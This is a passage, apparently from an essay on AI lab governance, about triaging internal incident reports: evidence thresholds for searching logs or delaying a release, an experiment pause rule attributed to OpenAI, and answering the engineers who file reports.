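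Triage also lets a company require stronger evidence at each stage. It can accept any report, search the logs when there is a small chance of a real problem, and delay a release only when the chance is larger, in line with the threshold formula. OpenAI's pause rule also fits the formula if pausing one experiment for a few hours causes little disruption. That is more likely once OpenAI finishes building tools that can stop one type of test without stopping the rest.

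The first person to read a report needs the skill to recognise an important one and the ability to get answers from whoever holds the logs. The engineer who sent the report also needs an answer, even if it is only "we found the cause, and it was the test setup", or they may decide that the next report isn't worth writing.
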